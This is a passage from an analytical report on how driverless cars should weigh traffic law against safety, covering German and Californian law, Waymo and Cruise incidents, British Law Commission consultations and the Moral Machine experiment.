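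Inside Global Tech lists both avoiding collisions and complying with traffic laws among the technical requirements. When the two conflict, a manufacturer can defend the car's decision by comparing it with what a competent and careful human driver would do. Such a driver would cross a solid line into a visibly clear lane to avoid a fallen cyclist, so it would be odd to call a car unsafe for doing the same. The comparison is less useful when the brakes have failed and every path leads to a person, because nobody has established what a competent and careful driver does then.

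The delivery van falls between these cases. Many careful drivers would wait, look and cross, but obeying traffic laws is a separate requirement, and some traffic codes forbid the crossing. Officials are still working on guidance to help authorities interpret the regulation consistently. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that the responsible working party discussed a revised version in September.

### Germany: which harms a car may compare

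Germany began with an ethics code of 20 rules for automated driving, which a government commission published in 2017. The code gave human life priority over animals and property. It also prohibited distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

The code was less definite about how the number of people harmed should count. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish a policy adopted before anyone knows who will be in danger, which can benefit every road user, from steering a car already heading for five identifiable people into a sixth, which uses that person to save the others. The code added that people who help create the risks of traffic must not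 sacrifice people who do not.

Parliament put part of this into law in 2021, in a new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The current text, amended in May 2026, is in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), from the German government's online collection of federal law. An automated vehicle that drives without a human driver must be able to comply with the traffic rules by itself. It must also have an accident-avoidance system that satisfies three conditions:

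- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives would damage different legally protected interests, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If every alternative endangers human life, it does not weigh lives by personal features.

The section omits both the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its allowance for reducing the number of injuries. A car with failed brakes may not favour a child over a pensioner. Whether it may favour five people over one depends on constitutional principles, including those the Federal Constitutional Court applied to the hijacked aircraft.

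The government kept the bill's wording general because it thought any list of individual dilemmas would be incomplete, according to the official reasons published as the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*. It preferred an abstract rule that sets limits for programmers, and added that any such rule must respect human dignity and the right to life.

The section also doesn't settle whether the car may take account of a pedestrian's own illegal conduct. The examples of personal features in the reasons are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. Crossing on red is conduct, so it doesn't obviously belong with these. A programmer who gave less protection to people crossing illegally might therefore argue that section 1e allows it. The car's other duties would still count against such a design, because it has to avoid harm to everyone and must follow traffic rules whatever the pedestrian does.

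### Germany: stop first, then ask a human

German law is much more specific on the delivery van. Under section 1e(2), number 3, a car must be able to put itself into a minimal-risk state if it could continue the journey only by violating road traffic law. It therefore has to stop, because the Act defines this state as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on, to give the greatest possible safety to the occupants and everyone else. According to the Bundestag's reasons, the car should also respond in proportion to the problem. It need not brake as hard as it can, but should stop at the next suitable opportunity.

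The car does not have to stay there. It must propose manoeuvres for continuing and send data about the situation to a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can approve manoeuvres or switch the driving function off. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company, but may look after several cars and needn't watch any of them continuously.

The supervisor must assess the manoeuvre the car proposes and approve it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The car then carries it out itself. In the van case, the car would stop behind the van, plan a path across the line and send the supervisor its view of the opposite lane. If that lane was clear, the supervisor would approve the path and the car would go round the van.

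The Bundestag's reasons give several similar examples. A stationary obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line. A broken traffic light stays red. A crashed vehicle leaves no way past except through the oncoming lane. A car has stopped on the hard shoulder and could crawl to the next lay-by, where its passengers could get out more safely.

According to the reasons, the supervisor approves a manoeuvre as permissible in the particular situation, even though it would break a rule in the abstract. On this view, the human is applying exceptions that the law already contains, which the car isn't yet good enough at recognising, rather than authorising lawbreaking. However, the statutory duty to approve doesn't spell out that limit. Its explicit conditions concern data quality and road safety, not the legality of the manoeuvre.

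When the car can't handle a situation and asks the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre, it must check the instruction and refuse it if carrying it out would endanger anyone, whether or not that person is taking part in traffic. If it refuses, it goes into a minimal-risk state. The supervisor can also stop a dangerous manoeuvre that the car suggests.

This procedure is far too slow for responding to a fallen cyclist. In its reasons for the Act, the Bundestag excludes from the procedure problems that arise suddenly and need an immediate response, and requires the car to deal with those alone. The regulation that implements the Act, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the car to avoid collisions by detecting other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, weighing the risks to all the interests affected, and predicting how everyone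 and everything will move. The car must then carry out a suitable manoeuvre, in particular braking or swerving.

The car's predictions assume that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared. At that rate, a vehicle ahead travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) could stop in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 10), or just under ten metres. This is very hard braking, so a car that plans for it has to leave a generous gap. That should reduce the number of emergencies in which the car must either cross a line on the road or collide with something.

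The provision on collision avoidance does not specify whether the car may cross a solid line when it swerves. It probably may if the other lane is clear. The duty to stop applies when a car could *continue its journey* only by breaking the law, whereas a car that swerves around a cyclist does so to prevent an injury. Giving human life the highest priority would also mean little if the rule against crossing a line could override it. Still, section 1e puts the duty to obey traffic rules in the same sentence as the duty to avoid harm, and the drafters could easily have written a more explicit exception.

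Germany also lets driverless cars drive only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. According to the Bundestag's reasons for the rule, places where a car can't follow the traffic rules don't qualify, which might exclude level crossings without barriers or roads that meet farm and forest tracks.

Since the amendment of May 2026, cars with European Union type approval have not needed a separate German operating permit. They must still meet the technical requirements of section 1e, including the duty to stop, and the other conditions for operation.

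### California: notices after the event

California's newest law on driverless cars deals mainly with what happens after a car breaks a traffic rule. The state does not require a car to get human approval first. Before the new law, police could put a parking ticket on a driverless car, but they could issue a citation for a moving violation only to a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Because there was no driver to cite, they could only report the incident to the company.

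Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, closed part of this gap on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer has to send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants the permits that driverless fleets need. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit.

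The law also responds to complaints from San Francisco's fire department, whose crews had repeatedly found driverless cars in their way. When emergency officials mark off an area electronically, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Under the DMV's accompanying rules, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and can face penalties if their cars enter an active emergency zone.

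A notice records that a car broke a rule but not whether breaking it was justified, so a company could receive the same kind of notice for crossing a line to avoid a cyclist as for crossing it to save a passenger half a minute. The company can explain the car's action to the DMV. This leaves the software more freedom than the German procedure does, but a developer learns only afterwards whether the regulator accepts its judgement.

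Regulators can suspend a company's permits to operate driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, wrongly treating the crash as a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

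The car's second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal-risk state. No traffic rule required it to move with a person underneath, so this was a software error, not a conflict between law and safety. But it is a warning for any system, including Germany's, that responds to uncertainty with a safe stop, because the car has to detect its surroundings well enough to determine which stop is safe.

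### Parking tickets

In the best-known count of violations by driverless cars, Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco during 2024, with fines totalling $65,065. The Washington Post reported the figures in March 2025, using data from the city's Municipal Transportation Agency. Waymo had roughly 300 cars in the city at the time, so they averaged about two tickets per car for the year, at about $110 each. The violations included obstructing traffic, ignoring street-cleaning restrictions and stopping in prohibited places.

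Some of these tickets followed from a deliberate choice. Waymo explained that a car may stop briefly in a commercial loading zone to let a passenger out if the alternatives are a congested main road or a place far from the destination. This may be slightly safer if the passenger avoids stepping out into heavy traffic, but the company is mainly weighing a parking rule against convenience and the flow of traffic, much as a human taxi driver does. These reasons don't excuse parking on a street due for cleaning, because the car can wait somewhere else.

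Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck is also a design choice, but it involves a conflict between two traffic rules rather than between a rule and anyone's safety.

### Stopped school buses

Passing a stopped school bus is far more serious. US states generally require drivers to stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove in front of a stopped bus and along its side while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was pulling out of, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car. The following month, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles.

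More cases came from Austin, where school buses carry cameras. By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year. The district said at least five of these happened in November after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were getting on and off buses, but the company declined.

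In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because a fault could make a car drive past a stopped bus, even after it had first slowed or halted. For a driverless fleet, such a recall normally means a software update rather than a garage visit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

According to the board's preliminary report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Asking a human, as German law requires in other circumstances, is therefore only as reliable as the human's view of the scene and attention to it.

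All of these school-bus cases were errors. The car should have stopped, both to obey traffic law and to protect the children. Waymo did not argue that passing the buses had prevented some greater harm.

Driverless cars can have a low injury rate and still commit violations like these. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Even if that figure is exactly right, it doesn't count violations that hurt nobody. Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody, but the rule against it exists because it could kill a child. Britain's two-part test therefore makes sense, because it requires a car to be both safe and legal.

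### How often do law and safety really conflict?

Of the violations described so far, only the San Francisco incident of April 2024 plausibly involved a real conflict between traffic law and people's safety. A Waymo taxi pulled out around a crowd on scooters and unicycles. The conflict explains why the car crossed the line, but not how long it stayed on the wrong side.

Nearly all the other incidents resulted from errors or design choices. The school bus incidents, the San Bruno U-turn and the Cruise car's attempt to pull over were errors. The incidents involving delivery trucks and at least some of the parking tickets reflected choices about convenience and the flow of traffic. None of these incidents forced the car to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable collision.

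Real conflicts may still be more common than this record suggests. Parking tickets are recorded in city databases, and school buses have cameras, but a car that briefly crosses a line to avoid a cyclist may leave no public record. If the manoeuvre works, there is no injury to report, and probably no officer sees it. Companies hold the sensor logs that could show how often this happens.

German law should eventually produce better evidence. A car's owner must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, the car changes lanes or swerves unexpectedly, or a conflict arises. One example of a conflict, from the Bundestag's reasons, is crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. The owner must also record how often and when a supervisor approves an alternative manoeuvre. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can collect these records to monitor safety and can give researchers data that don't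 identify anyone.

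## Should a machine follow rules or minimise harm?

Regulators want automated vehicles to drive both lawfully and safely, but they give little guidance on which aim should take priority when they conflict. One simple policy is strict compliance, under which the vehicle always follows the traffic code and departs from a rule only where the code itself allows an exception. Another is harm minimisation, under which the vehicle takes whichever action has the lowest expected harm and treats the code only as a guide to what is dangerous. Few people defend either policy without qualification, but the arguments for each show what a compromise has to preserve.

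### Arguments for strict compliance

Road users avoid one another largely by predicting what the others will do. If they base their predictions on the traffic code, a car that departs from it is harder to avoid. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) add in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that if people expect automated vehicles always to stop at a red light, one that drives through is arguably showing a lack of consideration for others, which is an offence in Britain.

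But people also base their predictions on habit, and drivers habitually bend some rules. Reed and colleagues cite a comparison by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. The comparison suggests that a cautious car isn't necessarily predictable, but it doesn't show that obeying the law caused the crashes, since a car can also hesitate where the law lets it go.

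Strict compliance also keeps elected bodies in control. Legislators decide how much risk to accept in return for mobility, and they put many of those decisions into the traffic code. Human drivers ignore some of these rules, but D'Amato and colleagues point out that if automated vehicles obey the code, changing it directly changes how the vehicles drive. If a council cut a speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour, automated vehicles would drive at 20.

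Legislators wrote the traffic code knowing that drivers, police officers and prosecutors would use some discretion, so a car that obeys every word may follow a stricter law than they intended. Programmers can also translate the same rule into software differently. A 2018 joint consultation paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission describes an American experiment in which someone was asked to drive at the speed limit for just over an hour. 52 programmers then wrote code to count the speeding violations in the recorded data. Their counts ranged from 0 to 932, largely because they chose different tolerances and disagreed about when one offence ended and the next began. Engineers will make such choices for a driverless fleet unless legislators make them first.

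Rules also make responsibility clearer. Investigators can check whether a car stayed in its lane far more easily than whether it weighed two risks properly. Some developers told the commissions that a car should never swerve if doing so breaks a road rule. They said it should brake instead, and that nobody would be liable because the car had followed every rule. One participant compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails to avoid a person on the track.

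Unlike a tram, a car can steer. The commissions considered a case where a child runs into the road too late for the car to stop in time, but the car could swerve onto a pavement that looks empty. They thought a driver who failed to swerve could be guilty of careless or dangerous driving, which is a more serious offence than driving on the pavement. So a company may still be to blame if its car obeys the rule against driving on the pavement and doesn't swerve.

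British insurance law may give companies a financial reason to make their cars follow traffic law strictly, even where swerving would be safer. The commissions noted that a person whose own fault led to the collision is unlikely to receive compensation, whereas a bystander hit by a swerving car might.

The forecasting argument is harder to answer. To minimise harm, a car must estimate how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt each person. D'Amato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system could accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. If the estimates are poor, a manoeuvre meant to protect people may injure them.

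In a hypothetical case, a child runs into the road, and the car can either brake in its lane or swerve onto the pavement. The software estimates a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring the child if the car stays in its lane. Swerving would certainly save the child, but the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone behind a hedge is about to step onto the pavement, and an 80 per cent chance that the car would seriously injure them if they did. It also estimates a 4 per cent chance that hitting the kerb would seriously injure the passenger.

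| | Software's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries from staying | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a hidden pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected injuries from swerving | 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.12 | 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.36 |
| Apparent or actual effect of swerving | 0.18 fewer injuries | 0.06 more injuries |

The car swerves because it calculates that this will prevent harm, but the swerve increases the expected harm. Swerving is more dangerous than staying once the true chance of a hidden pedestrian exceeds 32.5 per cent. Smaller errors can also combine to cancel the advantage of swerving. If the true chances of a hidden pedestrian and of injuring the child are both 20 per cent, swerving and staying are equally dangerous.

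A car that swerves whenever it estimates that swerving is less dangerous than staying on course will swerve most often when it has underestimated the danger of swerving or overestimated the danger of staying. Even if its estimates are right on average, the swerves it makes will therefore tend to be more dangerous than it predicted.

A defender of harm minimisation can reply that strict compliance also relies on a forecast that staying on the road will nearly always do less harm. The people who wrote the rule made that forecast without seeing the street. A car can also allow for its own errors. It could, for instance, swerve only if the expected harm from swerving is less than a third of the expected harm from staying. In the example, the software's estimate for swerving is 40 per cent of its estimate for staying, so the car brakes in its lane. If it has a clear view and the chance of a hidden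 pedestrian is only 1 per cent, swerving gives 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.048 expected injuries. That is 16 per cent of the expected injuries from staying, so the car swerves.

A margin doesn't help if the sensors have missed a pedestrian and the car assigns high confidence to a wrong forecast. But the forecasting argument mainly supports breaking rules rarely, and only with a good view, rather than never breaking them.

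### Arguments for minimising harm

Traffic rules exist mainly to make roads safer, so it seems perverse to follow one when that makes the roads more dangerous. Legislators also wrote the rules for people, who can interpret them sensibly. The commissions illustrate this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An engineer who defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that carries a person has to ban pushchairs too, while a lawyer considers the purpose of the rule and allows them.

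But rules can have purposes beyond preventing a particular injury. The road-safety charity Brake argued that people should be able to use pavements knowing that vehicles will never drive onto them, according to the 2019 analysis of the consultation responses by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart. A car that mounts the pavement whenever its calculations favour doing so removes that assurance, even if it never hits anyone.

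Legislators wrote the rules for people, which can also be a reason to hold machines to them more strictly. Professor Phil Goodwin told the commissions that tolerance of slight speeding allows for inaccurate old speedometers and brief lapses of attention, but these excuses don't apply to a computer.

Strictly obeying traffic law can also cause harm directly. *My Car Broke the Law*, a student editor's post for the Michigan Technology Law Review, describes a car merging onto a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires it to exceed the speed limit by one mile an hour. If its software forbids this, the car may have to brake hard when other drivers don't expect it. Likewise, a car that never crosses a stop line at a red light can hold up an ambulance.

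Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. This shows that obstruction is a problem, but not that obeying traffic law caused it, since a car that misreads the scene can also block a fire engine.

Supporters of strict compliance answer that a well-designed car would seldom get into these situations. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road-safety body, told the commissions that developers should program cars to avoid any need to speed out of danger. The argument is fairly convincing for the merging car, which can look for a gap earlier and adjust its speed gently, but less so for the child or the ambulance, because the car didn't create those emergencies and often couldn't have foreseen them.

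Bad rules are also more worrying in a large fleet than in a single driver who follows rules too rigidly, because every car with the same software repeats the same mistake. If a rule caused one needless injury in every million trips, it would cause about a hundred in a fleet that made a hundred million trips.

However, a fleet repeats a bad forecast or a badly drafted exception just as often. Its size is therefore a reason to prefer the policy whose mistakes are easier to find and correct. Rules have some advantage here, because outsiders can read a rule and object to it, whereas people may notice a faulty injury estimate only after several crashes.

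### Goodall's proposal and the cyclist's helmet

D'Amato and colleagues attribute the proposal that a car should minimise overall harm to Noah Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). If every path leads to a collision, the car compares the likely injuries and takes the path that does the least harm. If its brakes failed with five people ahead and one across the line, it would normally cross the line and hit the one person, whereas D'Amato and colleagues' ranked rules would keep it in its lane.

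Patrick Lin objected that a car that minimises harm could end up steering towards cyclists who wear helmets. Suppose it must hit one of two cyclists, who are alike except that only one wears a helmet. The helmeted cyclist is more likely to survive, so the car hits the person who took more care. Where the law requires helmets, that person is also the one obeying the law.

Someone who wants to minimise harm can reply that we should count the harm from the whole policy, not just from one crash. If cyclists learned that wearing a helmet made cars more likely to hit them, some would stop wearing one. They would suffer worse injuries in ordinary falls and collisions, which are far more common than dilemmas. A policy of ignoring helmets could therefore cause less harm overall.

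This reply depends on cyclists changing their habits, but dilemmas are so rare that perhaps hardly anyone would. The calculation would then again favour hitting the cyclist with the helmet. Many people would still think it unfair to put someone in more danger because they had protected themselves.

A developer could avoid this by programming the software to ignore helmets, much as German law forbids it to weigh lives by personal features. This policy would sometimes increase expected harm for the sake of fairness. It seems sensible, but it is no longer pure harm minimisation, because a rule limits what the software may take into account.

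The margin for forecasting errors would also help, because the car would swerve only for a large difference in estimated harm. A large difference in impact speed might justify a swerve, but a helmet may change the estimate too little, so the car would usually stay in its lane whether or not the cyclist wore one.

### When Reed and colleagues would allow a violation

Reed and colleagues take a position between the two policies. They want automated vehicles to be able to break a traffic rule for the sake of road safety, but they don't want manufacturers to decide what counts as safer. Instead, the software would follow an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of how good or bad different behaviours and outcomes are. Besides injuries, the function could also consider who is acting, how they act, and how other people perceive the action.

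They set several conditions:

- The car compares the risks of obeying and disobeying the rule, and disobeys only if that carries the lower overall risk of harm.
- Safety takes priority over comfort and travel time.
- Legislators approve the function after public consultation and tests in simulation, and governments revise it as they learn how the cars behave.
- Individual users can't alter it.

The last condition rules out the "ethical knob" that Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in 2017, which would let the occupant choose whether the car favoured its passengers, favoured other people or treated everyone equally. Reed and colleagues object that someone might choose the selfish setting and cause a pedestrian's death that another setting would have prevented.

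Their proposal would support democratic control, because legislators would set both the rules and the priorities behind them. It would also make responsibility clearer, because after a crash a manufacturer could show that the car had followed a public standard.

A goal function doesn't solve the forecasting problem. It can specify how bad it would be to injure a hidden pedestrian, but the car must still predict whether anyone is behind the hedge. Reed and colleagues don't supply a working function, and they acknowledged in 2021 that no legislature had done so. Britain's draft safety principles of 2026 neither rank safety and legality nor give them numerical weights. A minister might well be reluctant to publish how much danger to a bystander is acceptable to save a child.

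Reed and colleagues are wary of limiting the function to emergencies, because nobody can describe every emergency in advance. D'Amato and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by using a predicted collision as the trigger. This is easier to program, but it excludes the case of an ambulance stuck behind a waiting car.

### Three British test cases

In their 2018 consultation, the commissions asked, without taking a position, whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. The replies came from companies, public bodies, campaign groups and individuals who chose to respond, so they are a better guide to the range of informed opinion than to public opinion. The conditions below come from those replies and from the review by Reed and colleagues.

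| Proposed behaviour | Support | Conditions that supporters suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle | 70 of 124 | Very low speed; last resort |
| Mount the kerb to avoid a collision | 64 of 124 | Last resort; no danger to people on the pavement |
| Mount the kerb to keep traffic moving | 46 of 124 | Walking pace; clear, suitable surface |
| Exceed the speed limit slightly | About half of 123 | Brief; suited to the location; never just because a passenger asks |
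| Edge through pedestrians | About 30 of 125 | Low speed; warnings; possibly a human in control |

The Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses driving on a pavement to save a life, although a similar offence in an Act of 1835 has no such exception. Reed and colleagues found that proposals to let automated vehicles mount the kerb rely on five assumptions: doing so is less dangerous than staying on the road; a human driver would be justified in doing the same; the car can reliably detect kerbs, surfaces and pedestrians; it moves at about parking speed; and a person, on board or remote, manages its return to the road. They warn that these assumptions may not hold.

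The speed condition suits a car making room for an ambulance. It excludes most swerves to avoid a child, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour with no time to stop can't slow to parking speed before it mounts the kerb. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research agency, told the commissions that swerving would very rarely be the best response where the limit is 30 miles an hour. It also warned that the sensors might not capture enough of the pavement and that the kerb could make the car hard to control.

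Volvo suggested a more useful test. If a developer includes pavements among the places where the car can operate, the car should be able to deal with any conflict that arises there. Otherwise it should stay off them. Permission to use the pavement then depends on what the car can do rather than on how urgent the situation is.

Even a very capable car would face a question of fairness. The commissions considered a motorcyclist who has lost control on a bend. If the car swerved, it would greatly reduce the risk to the rider but create a small risk to an innocent passer-by. Someone who wants to minimise harm would have the car swerve if that lowered the total risk, but someone who gives priority to people who are behaving lawfully might not. Neither Volvo's test nor the five assumptions would settle this disagreement.

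**Exceeding the speed limit.** British police guidance generally reserves fixed penalties for drivers who exceed the limit by at least 10 per cent plus two miles an hour, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The commissions asked whether automated vehicles should have the same tolerance. Supporters wanted it so that vehicles could overtake quickly to avoid a collision, slow smoothly when the limit drops, or keep up with traffic. Some suggested allowing vehicles to exceed the limit for no more than five or ten seconds.

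Opponents replied that the tolerance governs enforcement and gives nobody permission to speed. Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would treat it as the new limit. The extra speed has a considerable physical effect, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed and is 36 per cent higher at 35 miles an hour than at 30.

Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the commissions the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry on a motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. The car may have to speed up to finish overtaking, but not if it can safely brake and drop back. An exception to the speed limit that lasted a few seconds, and applied only when braking would be more dangerous, would cover the hard cases without raising everyday speeds as a general tolerance would. A car with an accurate map doesn't need a tolerance where the limit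 drops, because it can slow down gradually beforehand.

**Edging through pedestrians.** If pedestrians know that a car will always stop for them, they can step in front of it whenever they like. The commissions mentioned a trial in which people knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. They also cited a game-theory study in which Fox and colleagues argued that a car can't make progress without a "credible threat" of some collision, however unlikely.

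Many respondents were shocked by the idea of a car edging towards pedestrians who block its way, especially because disabled people may be unable to move away in time. A car might also fail to recognise that a crowd has gathered around someone lying injured in the road. Strict compliance and harm minimisation mostly lead to the same decision here. The duty of care requires the car to stop, and stopping is also less risky in a single encounter. The case for edging forward depends on the long-term effect of letting pedestrians block traffic.

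Fox's response to the commissions allows for a gentler solution, because it describes the threat as either hitting people or imposing some other unpleasant consequence on them, which could include a loud warning. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished between moving forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately allowing the car to touch them. A car could sound a warning, creep forward and still stop before contact, although determined pedestrians could continue to block it.

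After reading the responses, the commissions concluded that nobody could write precise rules for every situation. They suggested that regulators set broad principles and discuss difficult cases with developers. In their final 2022 report, they recommended a permanent forum on road rules, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*. In their own summary of the report, the commissions called the acceptable level of risk a political question for the government.

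Tsipursky would also require manufacturers to identify high-risk situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with people's safety or with emergency directions, and to demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. In the case of the child and the pavement, a regulator could hide a dummy behind the hedge and test whether the car still swerves.

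## What do people want the car to do?

The British law commissions called the acceptable level of risk a political question, so public opinion matters. The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, in which participants judged whether a car should spare people who were obeying the law over people who were not. There is far less research on whether people would accept a car that breaks the law itself.

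### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part between June 2016 and December 2017. Each scenario showed an automated vehicle whose brakes had suddenly failed. Participants saw one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Every character in the car's path was certain to die.

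In one scenario, a female doctor is crossing ahead of the car against a "do not cross" signal. In the other lane, a male doctor is crossing on a "go ahead" signal. If the car stays on course it kills her, and if it swerves it kills him.

The experiment varied nine features. Six described the characters: their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were humans or pets. Visitors judged 13 scenarios per session, two for each of these features and one random scenario. The other three features varied alongside them: whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Many scenarios had no crossing signal.

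### Measuring a preference

Awad and colleagues expressed each preference as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the difference that one feature makes to a group's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. For lawfulness:

AMCE = (chance that people spare a lawful group) − (chance that they spare an unlawful group)

If people spare the lawful pedestrians in 70 per cent of the pairs that set a lawful group against an unlawful one, they spare the unlawful pedestrians in the other 30 per cent, and the AMCE is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An AMCE of 0 would mean that lawfulness made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that people always spared the lawful group. The share of pairs in which people spare the lawful group is (AMCE + 1) / 2.

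The AMCE is an average, so it does not show how individuals decide. An AMCE of 0.40 could mean that everyone leans moderately towards sparing lawful pedestrians, or that 40 per cent of people always spare them while the other 60 per cent ignore the signal.

Awad and colleagues give exact worldwide values for age and for staying on course, but not for lawfulness or the number of lives. Their main chart shows those two as unnumbered bars, so readers who want exact values have to calculate them from the published data. Charts in the supplement show approximate values for individual countries.

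| Preference | AMCE | Share of pairs in which people chose this |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people over older people | 0.49 worldwide | About 75% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 worldwide | 53% |
| The larger group over the smaller | Roughly 0.40 to 0.60 in most countries | 70% to 80% |
| Lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones | Roughly 0.25 to 0.45 in most countries | About 63% to 73% |

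The preference for saving more lives is therefore usually stronger than the preference for saving lawful pedestrians, and it is very widespread. Even in Japan, which had the lowest value of 130 countries (0.374), people spared the larger group in about 69 per cent of pairs, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues found that people driving a virtual car themselves also generally spared as many human-like figures as they could.

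The two ranges in the table don't show how many unlawful pedestrians people would sacrifice to save one lawful pedestrian. In the scenarios that tested the number of lives, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus one to four more. Lawful and unlawful groups usually differed in some other way, such as age or sex, which could outweigh the effect of lawfulness. Awad and colleagues expected the value for lawfulness to rise if they included more pairs of similar groups.

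Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked at 12.5 million of the decisions, all involving an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. When the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, and could swerve into an old man who was crossing legally, 65 per cent of people saved the boy. Similarly, 69 per cent saved a man who was crossing illegally, although this meant swerving into a cat that was crossing legally. Lawfulness affected people's choices, but most gave more weight to youth and to being human.

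### Whose obedience does "lawfulness" measure?

The lawfulness feature measures whether the potential victims were breaking the law, not whether people think the car should obey it. The experiment didn't specify whether the car was acting lawfully. A green signal for pedestrians normally means a red one for traffic, so some participants may have considered the car's violation as well as the pedestrians' conduct. The results can't separate these reasons because nobody asked participants about them.

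This limitation carries over to research on language models, which still uses the 2018 results for comparison. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones. A model could match people exactly on lawfulness and still differ from them on how readily a car should be allowed to break a traffic rule.

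### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated preferences separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and sorted the countries into three broad groups, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The average preference for lawful pedestrians was about equally strong in all three groups, but the preference for younger people was much weaker in the Eastern group.

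Individual countries still differed. The preference for lawful pedestrians tended to be stronger where people had more confidence in the law and the courts, as measured by the World Bank's rule-of-law index. The rank correlation was 0.30 across 122 countries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlation with national income per head was similar, at 0.34. Both correlations are modest. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, a country one standard deviation higher on the index had a preference only 3.4 percentage points stronger.

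"The Moral Machine experiment" suggests that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. That is plausible, but a correlation between countries can't establish the cause. People may also be more forgiving where pedestrians have few safe places to cross.

The preference for saving more lives had a stronger correlation, 0.5, with how individualistic a country's culture was. A manufacturer following local opinion would therefore have to adjust more than one priority from country to country.

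### Approving of a car and riding in it

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged the dilemmas from outside the car. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) also asked people to imagine themselves inside it. In one dilemma, the car had to kill either several pedestrians or its passenger. In every study, participants thought it morally better for the car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians. They held this view even when they imagined riding with a family member or their own child.

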